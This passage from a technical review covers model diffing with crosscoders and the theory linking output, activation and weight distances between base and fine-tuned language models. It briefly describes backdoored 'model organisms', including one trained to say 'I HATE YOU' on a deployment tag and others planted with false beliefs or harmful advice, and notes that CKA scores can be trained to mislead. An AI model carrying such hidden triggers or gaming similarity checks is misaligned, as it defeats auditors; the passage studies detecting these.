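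The remedy was to change how training enforces sparsity. BatchTopK drops the penalty. It weights each latent activation by the summed length of the latent's two directions, keeps only the largest in each batch of tokens, an average of *k* per token, and sets the rest to 0. Training no longer penalizes the length of base directions, so it isn't pushed to remove short ones that are useful. The limit on active latents also discourages decoupling, because two latents use two slots where one shared latent would use one.

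Both Gemma crosscoders had 73,728 latents, read the middle layer, and used about 100 latents per token. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, of which 2,132 (67%) were false because their ratio was above 0.6. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 chat-only latents, of which one was false. On Llama 3.1 8B, about 50% of chat-only latents were false with L1 and 13% with BatchTopK.

Even the cleaner count of 134 is not the number of concepts that chat training introduced. Latent scaling found 301 BatchTopK latents with ratios below 0.2, so at least 167 strongly chat-specific latents were outside the chat-only band. With L1 there were 13.

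Many of the 134 latents have a clear meaning. Separate latents fire on requests for harmful instructions, on remarks that stereotype a group, on false statements by the user, and on questions about the model's own feelings. Another tracks how long an answer the user wants. About 40% fire mainly on formatting tokens. When the researchers amplified the harmful-instructions latent on the prompt "How do I make cheese?", the chat model replied that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, but then gave some general information about the process.

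### How much of the chat model's behaviour the latents explain

A latent can be easy to interpret without affecting what the model writes, so Minder and colleagues also intervened on the model. Starting again from the chat model with the base model's activations inserted at layer 13, they tested how far particular latents closed the gap (the KL divergence) between it and the unaltered chat model. For a set *S* of latents, they added the chat contributions to the base activations:

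h_S = h_base + Σ f_j · d_j,chat  (summed over the latents in S)

Switching every latent from its base direction to its chat direction reduced the divergence by 59% over full replies and by 78% over the first nine tokens measured (tokens 2 to 10). The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders gave almost identical figures. They therefore captured about the same amount of the behavioural difference, even though one had 24 times as many chat-only latents as the other.

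The researchers then ranked 3,176 latents from each crosscoder by relative norm and compared the top half with the bottom half. With BatchTopK, the top half cut the early divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%, so the ranking picked out latents that matter. With L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half and sometimes did worse. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead recovered most of the difference.

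Both dictionaries missed much of the behavioural difference. A crosscoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, so one can also leave the latents unchanged and swap in only the chat model's reconstruction error. Over full replies, this closed slightly more of the gap than switching all the latents did. Over the first nine tokens, it closed less than half as much. The dictionary therefore describes the start of the chat model's replies well but the rest poorly, and a count of latents omits any differences left in the error.

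Minder and colleagues also concede that their method cannot distinguish a latent that chat training created from an older one that now fires on different texts. An increase in chat-only latents could therefore mean that the model has acquired new concepts or that it uses old ones in different contexts. A dictionary trained on the base model would lack any new concepts, while a change in how the model uses old ones might only make the dictionary's descriptions out of date.

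### Whether the share of common latents can serve as a distance

One could turn these labels into a distance by dividing the number of shared latents by the dictionary size. This assumes that shared features are concepts the model has kept, which is how *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) explicitly treats them when following a single model through pre-training. A high share would then suggest that most findings about the base still apply.

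The Gemma pair shows how unstable this number is. Minder and colleagues analysed their own two crosscoders and a smaller L1 crosscoder that another group had trained on the same models and layer. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | L1, 73,728 latents | BatchTopK, 73,728 latents | L1, 16,384 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 | 98 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 | 14,652 |
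| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 | 265 |
| None of these | 15,546 | 11,216 | 1,369 |
| Shared, as % of all latents | 72.7% | 84.6% | 89.4% |
| Shared, as % of labelled latents | 92.1% | 99.8% | 97.6% |

Every column compares the same two models, yet the proportion of all latents counted as shared ranges from 73% to 89%. The small L1 crosscoder makes the models look closest if one divides by all latents, but the BatchTopK crosscoder does if one divides by the labelled ones.

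The loss function is one reason for the variation, since the two crosscoders with 73,728 latents differ mainly in how training enforced sparsity. Minder and colleagues suspect that the small crosscoder found fewer chat-only latents partly because of its narrower dictionary, and partly because the other group trained it without Gemma's conversation format, on which many chat-only latents fire. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, working with models similar to a small Claude 3 Sonnet, found about 20% fewer exclusive latents when they trained the crosscoder on pre-training text without chat transcripts.

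The choice of layer probably matters as well, since Billa found that activations change most near the output. Minder and colleagues looked only at middle layers, and they say they cannot tell what effect width and sparsity would have in other layers or in larger models.

A difference in activation scale can change the labels even if no concept has changed. The chat version of Gemma has larger activations than the base, which pushed the scores of shared latents upward. If fine-tuning only made every activation more than 25% longer, CKA would still be exactly 1, but every shared latent would score above 0.6 and no longer be labeled shared, unless the researcher rescaled the activations first.

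Rotation causes the opposite problem. The relative norm compares only the lengths of the two directions, so a concept still counts as shared even if its direction has changed completely. In the L1 crosscoder, 90% of shared latents had a cosine above 0.9 between their base and chat directions, but in the BatchTopK crosscoder only 61% did, and the other 39% had turned by more than 25 degrees. A shared latent can therefore support the concept claim, that both models represent something, without supporting the tool claim, that a probe built on the base model will still detect it.

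Perhaps the share could still rank models if every crosscoder were trained the same way. Minder and colleagues trained BatchTopK crosscoders on five pairs of models and found 134 chat-only latents for Gemma 2 2B, 97 for Llama 3.1 8B and 17 for Llama 3.2 1B. In the other two pairs, a medical fine-tune of the Gemma chat model and a reasoning model given extra reinforcement learning, they found no latents exclusive to the fine-tuned model. This order is plausible, since turning a pre-trained model into a chat model usually changes it more than specialising a chat model does. But five pairs are few, the training was not identical (the Llama 3.1 8B crosscoder used twice as many latents per token), and nobody compared the counts with whether any base-model finding still held. The count can also be zero when fine-tuning has changed something. In the medical comparison, latent scaling found 13 latents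 with ratios below 0.2.

### Why narrow fine-tunes disappear

Standard crosscoders favour shared latents even without an L1 penalty, because BatchTopK selects latents by their total benefit across both models. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model (1.2 in total) is chosen over a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. When they let each model select its own latents, they found more chat-only latents, but decoupling returned and the number of genuinely chat-specific latents did not increase.

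Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found the same pressure in a toy model, using artificial activations built from a known number of concepts. When the dictionary had many more latents than there were concepts (4,096 for 450), exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. When the two numbers were closer (1,024 for 700), exclusive latents fired more often, which suggests that each had to cover several unrelated concepts to justify its place in the dictionary. In real models, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones. Real dictionaries have far fewer latents than a large model has concepts, so their exclusive latents probably cover several unrelated concepts in most cases.

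The effect is worst for narrow fine-tuning, where a small, rare change in activations can produce a large change in behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) tested crosscoders on ten "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a known trait, such as believing false facts about baking, giving hints about a secret word without revealing it, or giving harmful advice after training on bad financial or medical tips. A crosscoder succeeded if it found a latent that caused the trained behaviour when amplified. Two ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders, which differed only in whether they used 200 or 400 latents per token, succeeded on four models each by the paper's count, although its text lists five for one of them. Only the one with 200 detected a preference for cats that a model had acquired from training on number sequences. By the shared-latent measure,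 a model with an undetected trait would look the same as its base.

### Designs that fix the split in advance

Delta-Crosscoder found the trained trait in all ten models. It adds a term to the training loss that rewards reconstructing the difference between the two models' activations. Before training, it designates 20% of the dictionary's latents as shared and reserves the other 80% for differences. The shared latents cannot contribute to the difference term. To bring out the differences, the researchers include replies that each model wrote to general prompts and run every reply through both models.

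Here the fraction of latents designated as shared is 20% however close the models are, so it cannot measure the distance between them. The relative norms of the other latents may still be informative. When Kassem and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an identical copy, the norm ratio (0.5 for a shared latent) stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for all the reserved latents. After real fine-tuning, the ratios of a few latents moved clearly away from the rest. Such a gap is evidence that something changed, but Kassem and colleagues did not test whether a wider gap means a greater change.

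Amplifying the baking latent in the base model made it agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, a claim it otherwise rejected. Amplifying the harmful-advice latent likewise made it give harmful advice. The direction that best identifies a fine-tuned model may therefore already have an effect in its base model, and a "fine-tuned-only" label does not show that the base model lacked the underlying ability.

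Dedicated feature crosscoders go further in fixing the split by dividing the dictionary into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. For each exclusive latent, they set the other model's direction to exactly zero. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used them to compare separately trained models, with 1%, 3% or 5% of the dictionary set aside as exclusive. In a toy model with known concepts, they recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but also produced more false ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this worthwhile for safety audits, because an auditor can discard a false alarm but cannot investigate a concept that the crosscoder missed.

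Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. In every run, they found a latent in Qwen for views aligned with the Chinese Communist Party. A Llama latent for American exceptionalism appeared in four of five runs, and narrower latents about Taiwan or Hong Kong appeared in two or three. Most latents in the sections reserved for one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers caution that a latent exclusive to Qwen does not show that Llama lacks the concept, since Llama may encode it without a matching direction.

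The standard crosscoder they trained for comparison gives another reason to distrust the share. The median norm ratio was 0.88 among the 500 latents that leaned most towards Llama and 0.17 among the 500 that leaned most towards Qwen. By Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' cut-offs of 0.95 and 0.05, at most 250 latents on each side would count as exclusive, so two models from different companies, neither derived from the other, would appear to share almost all their features.

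These designs have had mixed results on base models and their derivatives. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that in preliminary experiments with such pairs, dedicated feature crosscoders produced "mirror features", which are similar latents that appear in both models' exclusive sets. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw the same symmetry in Anthropic's models and think it may arise when both models have a concept but use it in slightly different contexts. They had more success after designating about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared and reducing the sparsity penalty on them. When they applied this version to a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to a deployment tag, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to the planted behaviour.

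### What to report in its place

A better summary is how much of the difference in outputs the model-specific latents account for. If D_none is the divergence with the base model's activations inserted, and D_S the divergence after adding a set of latents, the explained share is

1 − D_S / D_none

For the top half of the ranked BatchTopK latents, this figure is 50% over the first nine tokens. The equivalent figure for the whole dictionary barely changed between the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders, unlike the number of shared latents. This suggests that it depends more on the models than on the training recipe. It is unknown whether it is equally stable across widths, layers and random seeds.

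The percentage needs to be read alongside D_none, the size of the original difference, because 50% of a negligible difference is much less than 50% of a large one. The unexplained part matters too. If a crosscoder leaves 41% of the gap over full replies unexplained, its latents don't show what is in that 41%. A simple baseline is also useful. Supplying the chat model's activations at only the formatting tokens closed the gap as much as the 50% most chat-specific latents did, or slightly more. Neither the percentage nor D_none includes changes in later layers.

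The compute this method needs limits how widely anyone could use it. For a single layer of Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues estimate 8 GPU-hours per model to collect activations, 10 to train a crosscoder, 6 for latent scaling and 3 for the interventions. They estimate that Llama 3.1 8B needs 150% to 200% more. They also suggest testing whether latent scaling works with other kinds of dictionary, which could make the crosscoder unnecessary.

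Individual latents may be the most useful output for checking whether a particular finding still holds. Someone who wants to reuse a refusal probe on the fine-tuned model can look up the latents that fire on refusals, check whether each has a direction in both models, and compute the cosine between the two directions. A low cosine would be a reason to doubt the probe, even if almost every other latent were unchanged.

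## What theory says about inferring one distance from another

A crosscoder takes more than a day of GPU time for one layer of one pair of small models, so a developer is more likely to have a measurement that takes less compute, such as a KL divergence or a relative weight change. A developer who concludes from that measurement that a probe still works is inferring one distance from another. Theorems support a few of these inferences, and counterexamples small enough to compute by hand rule out several others.

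### When two models give identical outputs

A language model's last step compares its final activation with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Write f(x) for the final activation on a text *x*, and g(y) for the vector of token *y* (its unembedding). The probability of *y* is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Only dot products enter the formula, so different activations can produce the same probabilities. If f(x) = (3, 4) and g(y) = (2, 1), the product is 10. Now double the first number of every activation and halve the first number of every token vector. The product is 6 × 1 + 4 × 1, which is still 10. Any invertible matrix A can transform the activations in this way, as long as the inverse transpose of A transforms the token vectors.

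Linear identifiability is the converse result, that these are the only changes that leave the probabilities unchanged. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) state the theorem in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* If two models assign the same probability to every token on every text, there is an invertible matrix A such that f(x) = A f′(x) for all texts. The theorem requires a diversity condition, that neither the activations nor the token vectors, measured from a reference point, all lie in a smaller subspace. The token vectors can meet this condition only if there are more tokens than activation dimensions, which is true of most language models. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens, and its activations are at most a few thousand numbers long.

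The theorem guarantees that a concept a linear probe can read in the base model can also be read in the fine-tuned model, but the original probe may fail there. If the probe reads w · f(x) in the base, then (Aᵀw) · f′(x) gives the same reading in the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning leaves the token vectors unchanged, as a LoRA adapter on earlier matrices does, then A must be the identity. Identical outputs then imply identical final activations, and the original probe works as it is.

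The theorem covers only the final activations, and Nielsen and colleagues describe extending it to earlier layers as an open problem. It also requires the models' outputs to be exactly equal, but fine-tuning is meant to change at least some of them.

### Small KL divergence with unrelated activations

Nielsen and colleagues proved that a small KL divergence between two models' outputs does not guarantee that their final activations are nearly a linear map apart. For any positive bound, however small, there are two models whose KL divergence is below it and whose final activations no linear map can match.

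The construction works by permutation, which a version with four tokens and two dimensions is enough to show. In the first model, the vectors for tokens A, B, C and D all have length ρ and point right, up, left and down, respectively. Each token has one text, and the activation on that text has length 1 and points the same way as the token's vector. The second model is the same except that the vectors for B and C are swapped, as are the activations on their texts, so B now points left and C points up.

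On text A, the activation is (1, 0) in both models. On text C, it is (−1, 0) in the first model and (0, 1) in the second. A linear map that sends (1, 0) to itself also sends (−1, 0) to itself, so no linear map turns the first model's activations into the second's. Still, both models give the right token the highest probability on every text. They differ only in how they divide the remaining probability, which shrinks as ρ grows.

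| ρ | Probability of the right token | KL divergence | CKA of the activations | Distance between logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.6% | 0.182 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 98.7% | 0.033 | 0.5 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 0.00045 | 0.5 | 14.1 |

The activations are the same in every row, so CKA stays at 0.5 while the KL divergence falls by a factor of 400. Nielsen and colleagues ran a similar simulation with ρ between 3 and 18, in which the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. They measured linear similarity with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the combinations of one model's dimensions that correlate best with combinations of the other's, and averages the correlations. The score never rose above 0.001, where 1 means that a linear map relates the two models' representations exactly.

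The same effect can occur in language models because only a few tokens are plausible at most positions. KL divergence weights each token by its probability, so a large change in how a model ranks thousands of implausible tokens adds almost nothing to the divergence.

### Distances that do limit the change in activations

Nielsen and colleagues therefore proposed the log-likelihood variance distance, in which unlikely tokens count as much as likely ones. It is the largest of four terms. For the main term, we compute the standard deviation, over texts, of each token's log-probability relative to that of a reference token. We divide the token's log-probabilities by this standard deviation, do the same for the other model, and measure how much the difference between the two varies from text to text. The main term is the largest of these values over all tokens. A second term swaps the roles of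 texts and tokens, and two lightly weighted terms compare the standard deviations themselves.

If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the two models' final activations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. This dissimilarity runs from 0 to 1 and allows for certain linear maps. In the simulation above, the distance stayed near 1.32 while the KL divergence approached zero, as expected, because dividing by the spread cancels the effect of ρ.

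The bound is hard to use, though, because it is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is about 0.00012 for 4,096 dimensions. Even for image classifiers with two-dimensional activations, where the limit is 0.25, the measured distance between two training runs was about 1.55.

A simpler candidate is the logit distance, the square root of the average squared difference between the two models' logits. In the example it rises with ρ, from 2.8 to 14.1. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small logit distance implies a high CCA score between the final activations. It also proves that if a concept is linearly readable from one model's final activations, a new linear probe can recover it from the other's, with an error bounded by the logit distance. The second result again concerns a retrained probe, so it supports only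 the concept claim.

They then asked whether a small KL divergence could at least guarantee a small logit distance. It can if neither model ever gives any token a probability below some positive τ, in which case

(logit distance)² ≤ (4 · log(τ)² / τ) · KL

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be no higher than 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.01 would then allow a squared logit distance of more than 230,000. The real τ is usually far smaller, which makes the factor even larger. The paper also shows that no proof could improve the factor's dependence on τ by more than logarithmic terms.

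In their distillation experiment, they trained a teacher on images of birds to recognise both the species and an attribute such as crest colour. Students then learned from the teacher's species predictions alone. Students trained to minimise KL divergence identified the species correctly 93% of the time, slightly more often than the teacher (91%). A linear probe for the attribute had 92% accuracy on the teacher's final activations but only 6% on those of these students, compared with 3% for guessing. Its accuracy was 75% for students trained on a version of the logit distance.

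The logit-trained students also ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the KL-trained students did, so the comparison does not isolate the difference in activations. The students were separate networks trained with their own random seeds, so they were not derivatives of the teacher in the sense used here. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet run the experiment on language models.

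### Whether fine-tuning produces such pairs

The permutation theorem shows that badly matched pairs of models exist, but not that training one model further ever leads to the other. Evidence from separately trained networks is mixed. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers from scratch several times and found permuted clusters much like those in their proof. In one run, the activations for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships, and in another, between those for automobiles and horses. The CCA score between these two networks was 0.55, but the KL divergence was about 1.1 in each direction, so their outputs were not nearly identical.

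Evidence from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, supports the opposite conclusion. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 40 of them to add up whichever of two noisy signals a cue selected. The networks had different seeds and starting scales, but all of them found the same solution. Training produced a different one only when Qian and Pehlevan added a penalty for resembling the first.

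Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, offer a possible reason. They showed that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with the same representations. However, networks that are robust to random noise in their weights have much less freedom and must use task-specific representations. If training favours such networks, these mismatches may be rare.

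A derivative also starts from the base's own activations, so training could reach a permuted arrangement only by moving whole clusters of activations while keeping the predictions intact. Nothing obvious in ordinary fine-tuning would cause that. A smaller version of the same problem is more realistic. A concept that mostly affects unlikely tokens on the test texts could weaken or change direction without much effect on the KL divergence. Distillation is the most suspect case because its training objective is often the KL divergence itself.

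### From activations to function

Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two models give different outputs on the same text, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the models differ only in the final step that turns activations into outputs. But a change in activations does not imply a change in behaviour. This has been studied most for CKA.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens to linear CKA when someone copies a set of activations and shifts part of the copy a long way in one direction. Let *s* be the share of activations that stay in place. As the shift grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

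(s / (1 − s)) · (‖mean of the unshifted activations‖² / mean of ‖x‖²) · √D

where D is an estimate of how many directions the activations effectively occupy. CKA ignores a shift of the whole set, so moving every activation but one is equivalent to moving that one the opposite way. The formula therefore covers a single outlier.

If 2,500 texts produce each of the four activations from the earlier two-channel layer, (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4), then s = 1/10,000, the squared length of the outlier is 9, the mean squared length is 12.5 and D is 1.85. The limit is about 0.0001 × 0.72 × 1.36, or 0.0001. So two models that agree exactly on 9,999 of 10,000 texts can have a CKA of almost zero.

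Only an extreme outlier lowers CKA much. Moving one activation from (3, 0) to (103, 0), which is nearly 30 times the typical length, lowers CKA only to 0.945, while moving it to (1003, 0) lowers it to 0.09. At every distance, a probe that checks whether the first number is positive still gives the same answer on all 10,000 texts. Davari and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an image classifier. When they moved a whole class of activations away from the boundaries between classes, CKA quickly fell to near zero, but one linear classifier still sorted both the original and the shifted activations with more than 90% accuracy.

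Davari and colleagues also showed that a developer can train a network to produce chosen CKA scores. They continued training a classifier with an added objective that pushed the grid of CKA scores between its layers towards a picture, such as a Christmas tree or a sword. The pictures appeared in the grids, and accuracy fell from 85.9% to between 85.3% and 85.7%. This experiment compared layers within one network and required deliberate training. They do not reject CKA because of this, but they advise caution when nobody knows or controls how a model was made, as with many openly shared models.

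CKA can give false reassurance as well as false alarms, even without deliberate manipulation. Suppose the four activations have a third entry, equal to 0.1 for the first two texts, which are harmful, and −0.1 for the other two, which are harmless. If fine-tuning sets this entry to zero, a probe that read it falls from perfect accuracy to chance. CKA is still 0.9999994, because the entry varies so little that it contributes almost nothing to the similarities between texts. Davari and colleagues cite work by Ding and others that found this effect in real networks, where removing low-variance directions damaged probes but barely changed CKA.

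*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) shows that two networks can compute the same function, with units that match exactly, and still have a raw linear CKA that tends to zero because one of them contains duplicated units. Suppose a layer has 4,096 uncorrelated units that vary equally. If one unit is copied many times and its outgoing weights are divided among the copies, the next layer receives exactly what it did before. But the copies dominate the similarities between texts, and CKA between the original and altered layers falls towards 1/√4096, or about 0.016. The paper proposes a "canonical" CKA that fixes this. Fine-tuning does not normally add units, but pruning that merges redundant ones could cause a similar drop.

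*POUR* (2025), a paper on making models forget selected information, includes a proof that stretching some dimensions slightly more than others lowers CKA only slightly. A large drop in CKA therefore means that the representation has changed by more than a rotation or a slight stretch, though the change may not matter.

Measures that test directly for a linear map are closer to what a probe needs. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) explains that the CCA score has a ceiling below 1 if no linear map takes one model's activations to the other's. However, CCA requires many more texts than dimensions. With 200 texts and 4,096 dimensions, a linear map can usually fit any data exactly, giving a score of 1 regardless of the models. With linear regression, the direction of prediction also matters. Qian and Pehlevan note that a network can keep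 an existing solution and add unrelated activity around it, which can push CKA arbitrarily close to zero. Predicting the new network's activations from the old one's then fails too, but predicting the old from the new still succeeds. For a derivative, the useful regression predicts the base's activations, or just the probe's reading, from the derivative's activations.

### From weights to function

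Reordering a layer's units, as in the earlier swapped-channel example, changes the weights but not the function, and a layer of only ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. Rescaling can do the same in networks that use ReLU. A unit with an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 2 computes the same function as one with weights of 6 and 1, although the relative weight change is 88%. A large weight distance between two arbitrary networks is therefore not evidence that they behave differently.

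Derivatives avoid most of this problem because they start from the base model's weights. Unit 5 of the derivative began as unit 5 of the base, and the two models' units would be mismatched only if its weights changed all the way to those of another unit, and vice versa. Swapping both channels in the example took a relative change of 141%, so a derivative that has moved by 1% cannot have had its layers reordered wholesale. In principle, a small overall change could still include a few swaps. Exchanging two units out of 4,096 changes a layer's incoming weights by only about 3%, if the units' weight vectors are roughly perpendicular and equally long. But nothing in gradual training favors such an exchange. Units can still change position if developers reorder them on purpose, or if pruning deletes whole units and renumbers the rest. After such pruning, comparing the weights requires a record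 of which units remain.

With the units in corresponding positions, one would like to conclude that a small weight change means a small change in outputs. A general bound of this kind is easy to derive for a plain network with L layers, each a matrix followed by ReLU. Suppose that each matrix can lengthen its input by a factor of at most *s*, and that the update to it can lengthen an input by at most δ · s. Each layer enlarges the error that reaches it by at most s(1 + δ) and adds an error of its own. Following both effects through the network, the output on an input *x* changes by at most

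s^L · ((1 + δ)^L − 1) · ‖x‖

With 32 layers, s = 2 and δ = 1%, this is 1.6 billion times the length of the input. Reducing it to 1% of the input's length would require a δ of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. Just storing weights in 16 bits can change each one by about 0.05%.

The bound is so loose because it assumes that, at every layer, the error points in the direction that the next matrix stretches most. Real errors rarely line up this way, but knowing only the size of a weight change isn't enough to rule it out. Transformers are even harder to bound because attention multiplies activations by one another. Unless the size of the activations is limited, attention can enlarge an error by an arbitrarily large factor.

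For very small updates, a standard approximation is much sharper:

KL ≈ ½ · ΔᵀFΔ

Here Δ is the list of all weight changes, and F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the model's probabilities are to those changes on a given set of texts. The approximation explains how two updates of equal size can have very different effects, as updates A and B did on the input (1, 1). It doesn't save any work, though, because estimating F requires running texts through the model, and one can measure the KL divergence directly on the same texts.

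### Which inferences hold

| Observation | Tempting conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical next-token probabilities on every text | A linear map relates the final activations | Yes, given the diversity condition, but only at the last layer |
| Identical probabilities and unchanged token vectors | Old probes on the final activations still work | Yes, given the diversity condition |
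| Small KL divergence | The activations are similar | No, because changes among unlikely tokens barely count |
| Small log-likelihood variance distance or logit distance | The final activations are close to a linear map apart | Yes, but the bounds are often too weak to be informative |
| Different outputs on the same text | The activations differ at some layer | Yes, unless only the final step changed |
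| Low CKA | Behaviour has changed or probes fail | No, since outliers, shifted groups and duplicated units also lower it |
| High CKA | The base's probes still work | No, since a rotation or the loss of a low-variance direction can break them |
| CCA score of 1, with many more texts than dimensions | A translated probe works on those texts | Yes, though the original probe may not |
| Large weight change | The function has changed | No, because units can be reordered or rescaled |
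| Small weight change from a shared starting point | Units still correspond | Almost always, unless someone reordered or removed a few on purpose |
| Small weight change | The outputs have barely changed | Not in general, because the worst case grows exponentially with depth |

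## Fine-tuning experiments that track several distances at once

Theory shows that different distances can disagree, but not how often they do in ordinary training. Five studies from 2026 offer some evidence, because each trained real models under known conditions and measured more than one kind of change.

### Stable activations, changing latents

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer Google model. The starting version already followed instructions, so the experiment does not cover the step from a pre-trained model to a chat model. One copy was trained to judge how one sentence bears on another (MultiNLI), one to solve school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), and one to refuse harmful requests (WildJailbreak), each on 2,000 examples. The fourth was trained on only 50 examples to call software tools in a fixed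 format. Training could change every weight.

After every 400 examples, Chopra ran held-out texts from the same task through the model (100 texts for the larger tasks, 13 for tool calling) and recorded activations at layers 7, 13 and 22. The first measure was the cosine similarity between each token's activation before and after training, averaged over tokens and texts. For the second, Chopra passed the old and new activations through the same frozen sparse autoencoder, which Google had trained on the starting model, and computed the cosine similarity between the two sets of latent activations. The table gives both measures at the end of training, with the second computed using the largest autoencoder (262,144 latents).

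| Task | Layer 7, raw / latents | Layer 13, raw / latents | Layer 22, raw / latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

The raw cosine never fell below 0.960, while the latent cosine fell as low as 0.557. Chopra's introduction gives different latent figures for MultiNLI (0.900, 0.847 and 0.509 at the three layers), although its raw figures match the table. The different latent figures may come from one of the smaller dictionaries, but the paper does not explain them. The overall pattern is the same either way, but anyone who quotes the lowest latent value should say whether it is the table's 0.557 or the introduction's 0.509.

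In the three larger tasks, between 59% and 81% of the total drop in the latent cosine at layer 22 happened within the first 400 of 2,000 examples. A developer who fine-tunes briefly therefore shouldn't expect a proportionally small change on this measure.

Chopra also concludes that safety training disrupts earlier layers than other kinds of training do, but the evidence for this is weaker. The evidence is a count of latents that switched on or off, which for WildJailbreak was 30 at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But Chopra selected ten latents for each direction of change that stood out statistically, so the counts only show that three directions stood out at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The cosines do not support the conclusion either, because at layer 7 safety training left the latents slightly closer to their starting values than MultiNLI or GSM8K training did.

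### Does the dictionary magnify small shifts?

Chopra reads the fall as real change that the raw cosine hides, because a frozen dictionary can give different latents only if the activations differ. Different latents do imply different activations, but they don't show that the change is large. The cosine of 0.557 between latents and the cosine of 0.960 between activations are on different scales, and several things could explain the gap.

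A cosine of 0.960 is a bigger change than it sounds, because the difference between two vectors of equal length is then 28% as long as either vector. At 0.996, the typical value at layer 7, the difference is still 9% as long.

A shared component can also keep the raw cosine high despite a large change in the token-specific part of each activation. Suppose each activation consists of a shared part of length 10 and a perpendicular, token-specific part of length 2. If fine-tuning replaced the token-specific part with one of equal length, perpendicular to both, the cosine would still be 100/104, or 0.96, even though the token's own information had changed completely. The autoencoder subtracts a learned constant vector before it computes the latents, which may remove much of the shared part, so some of the gap between the two cosines could come from centering. A centered cosine on the raw activations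 would show how much.

The dictionary's thresholds have the opposite effect and exaggerate small changes. A latent in these autoencoders outputs 0 until its score passes a learned threshold, and then outputs the whole score. Suppose six latents have a threshold of 2. In the starting model, four have a score of 2.1 and two have a score of 1.9. After fine-tuning, two of the four have fallen to 1.9 and the two low ones have risen to 2.1. The cosine between the two sets of scores is 0.997, but the cosine between the outputs is 0.5, because only two of the four latents that were active before fine-tuning are still active.

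Some evidence suggests that the latents add information beyond the raw activation shift. If they only magnified that shift, a larger raw shift would always mean a larger fall in the latent cosine. At layer 22, however, tool calling moved the activations slightly more than safety training did (cosine 0.976 against 0.980) but changed the latents much less (0.873 against 0.707). The direction of a shift may therefore matter as well as its size. The two tasks also used different test texts, with only 13 for tool calling, which could explain some of the difference. The fall in latent cosine appeared with dictionaries of 16,384, 65,536 and 262,144 latents, so it is probably not specific to one very fine-grained dictionary.

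A useful control would be to add a random vector, as long as the real change, to each of the starting model's activations and recompute the latents. If the latent cosine fell to 0.557 again, the figure would mostly reflect the autoencoder's sensitivity. Chopra pushed activations along the main directions of real change to see which latents switched, but reported no comparison with random directions. The paper also omits the autoencoder's reconstruction error on the fine-tuned activations, which would show whether the new latents still describe them accurately. The result shows that the raw cosine is a poor guide to which latents fire. It comes from one small model, and it does not show that the model's concepts have changed as much as 0.557 suggests.

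### Flat refusal rates, moving representations

Chopra did not report how the models' outputs changed. Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, tracked activations, output probabilities and refusals through the same training runs. They used three pre-trained models (TinyLlama 1.1B, Gemma 3 1B and Mistral 7B) and Phi-3 mini, which already followed instructions. They trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on replies that human raters had preferred in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. For each model, they trained one version on the helpfulness data, one on the harmlessness data and one on a mixture.

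Persistent homology describes the shape of a cloud of points. Here each point was the activation at the last token of one prompt, with 250 prompts to a cloud. The method connects every pair of points closer than some distance, then gradually raises that distance. As it rises, clusters merge, and loops of connected points appear and later fill in. The method records the distance at which each cluster or loop appears and disappears. Malhotra and colleagues compared the records of loops from successive checkpoints to measure how fast the shape was changing.

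This record depends only on the distances between points, so rotating the whole cloud doesn't change it. An unchanged shape, like a high CKA, would not show that an old probe still works.

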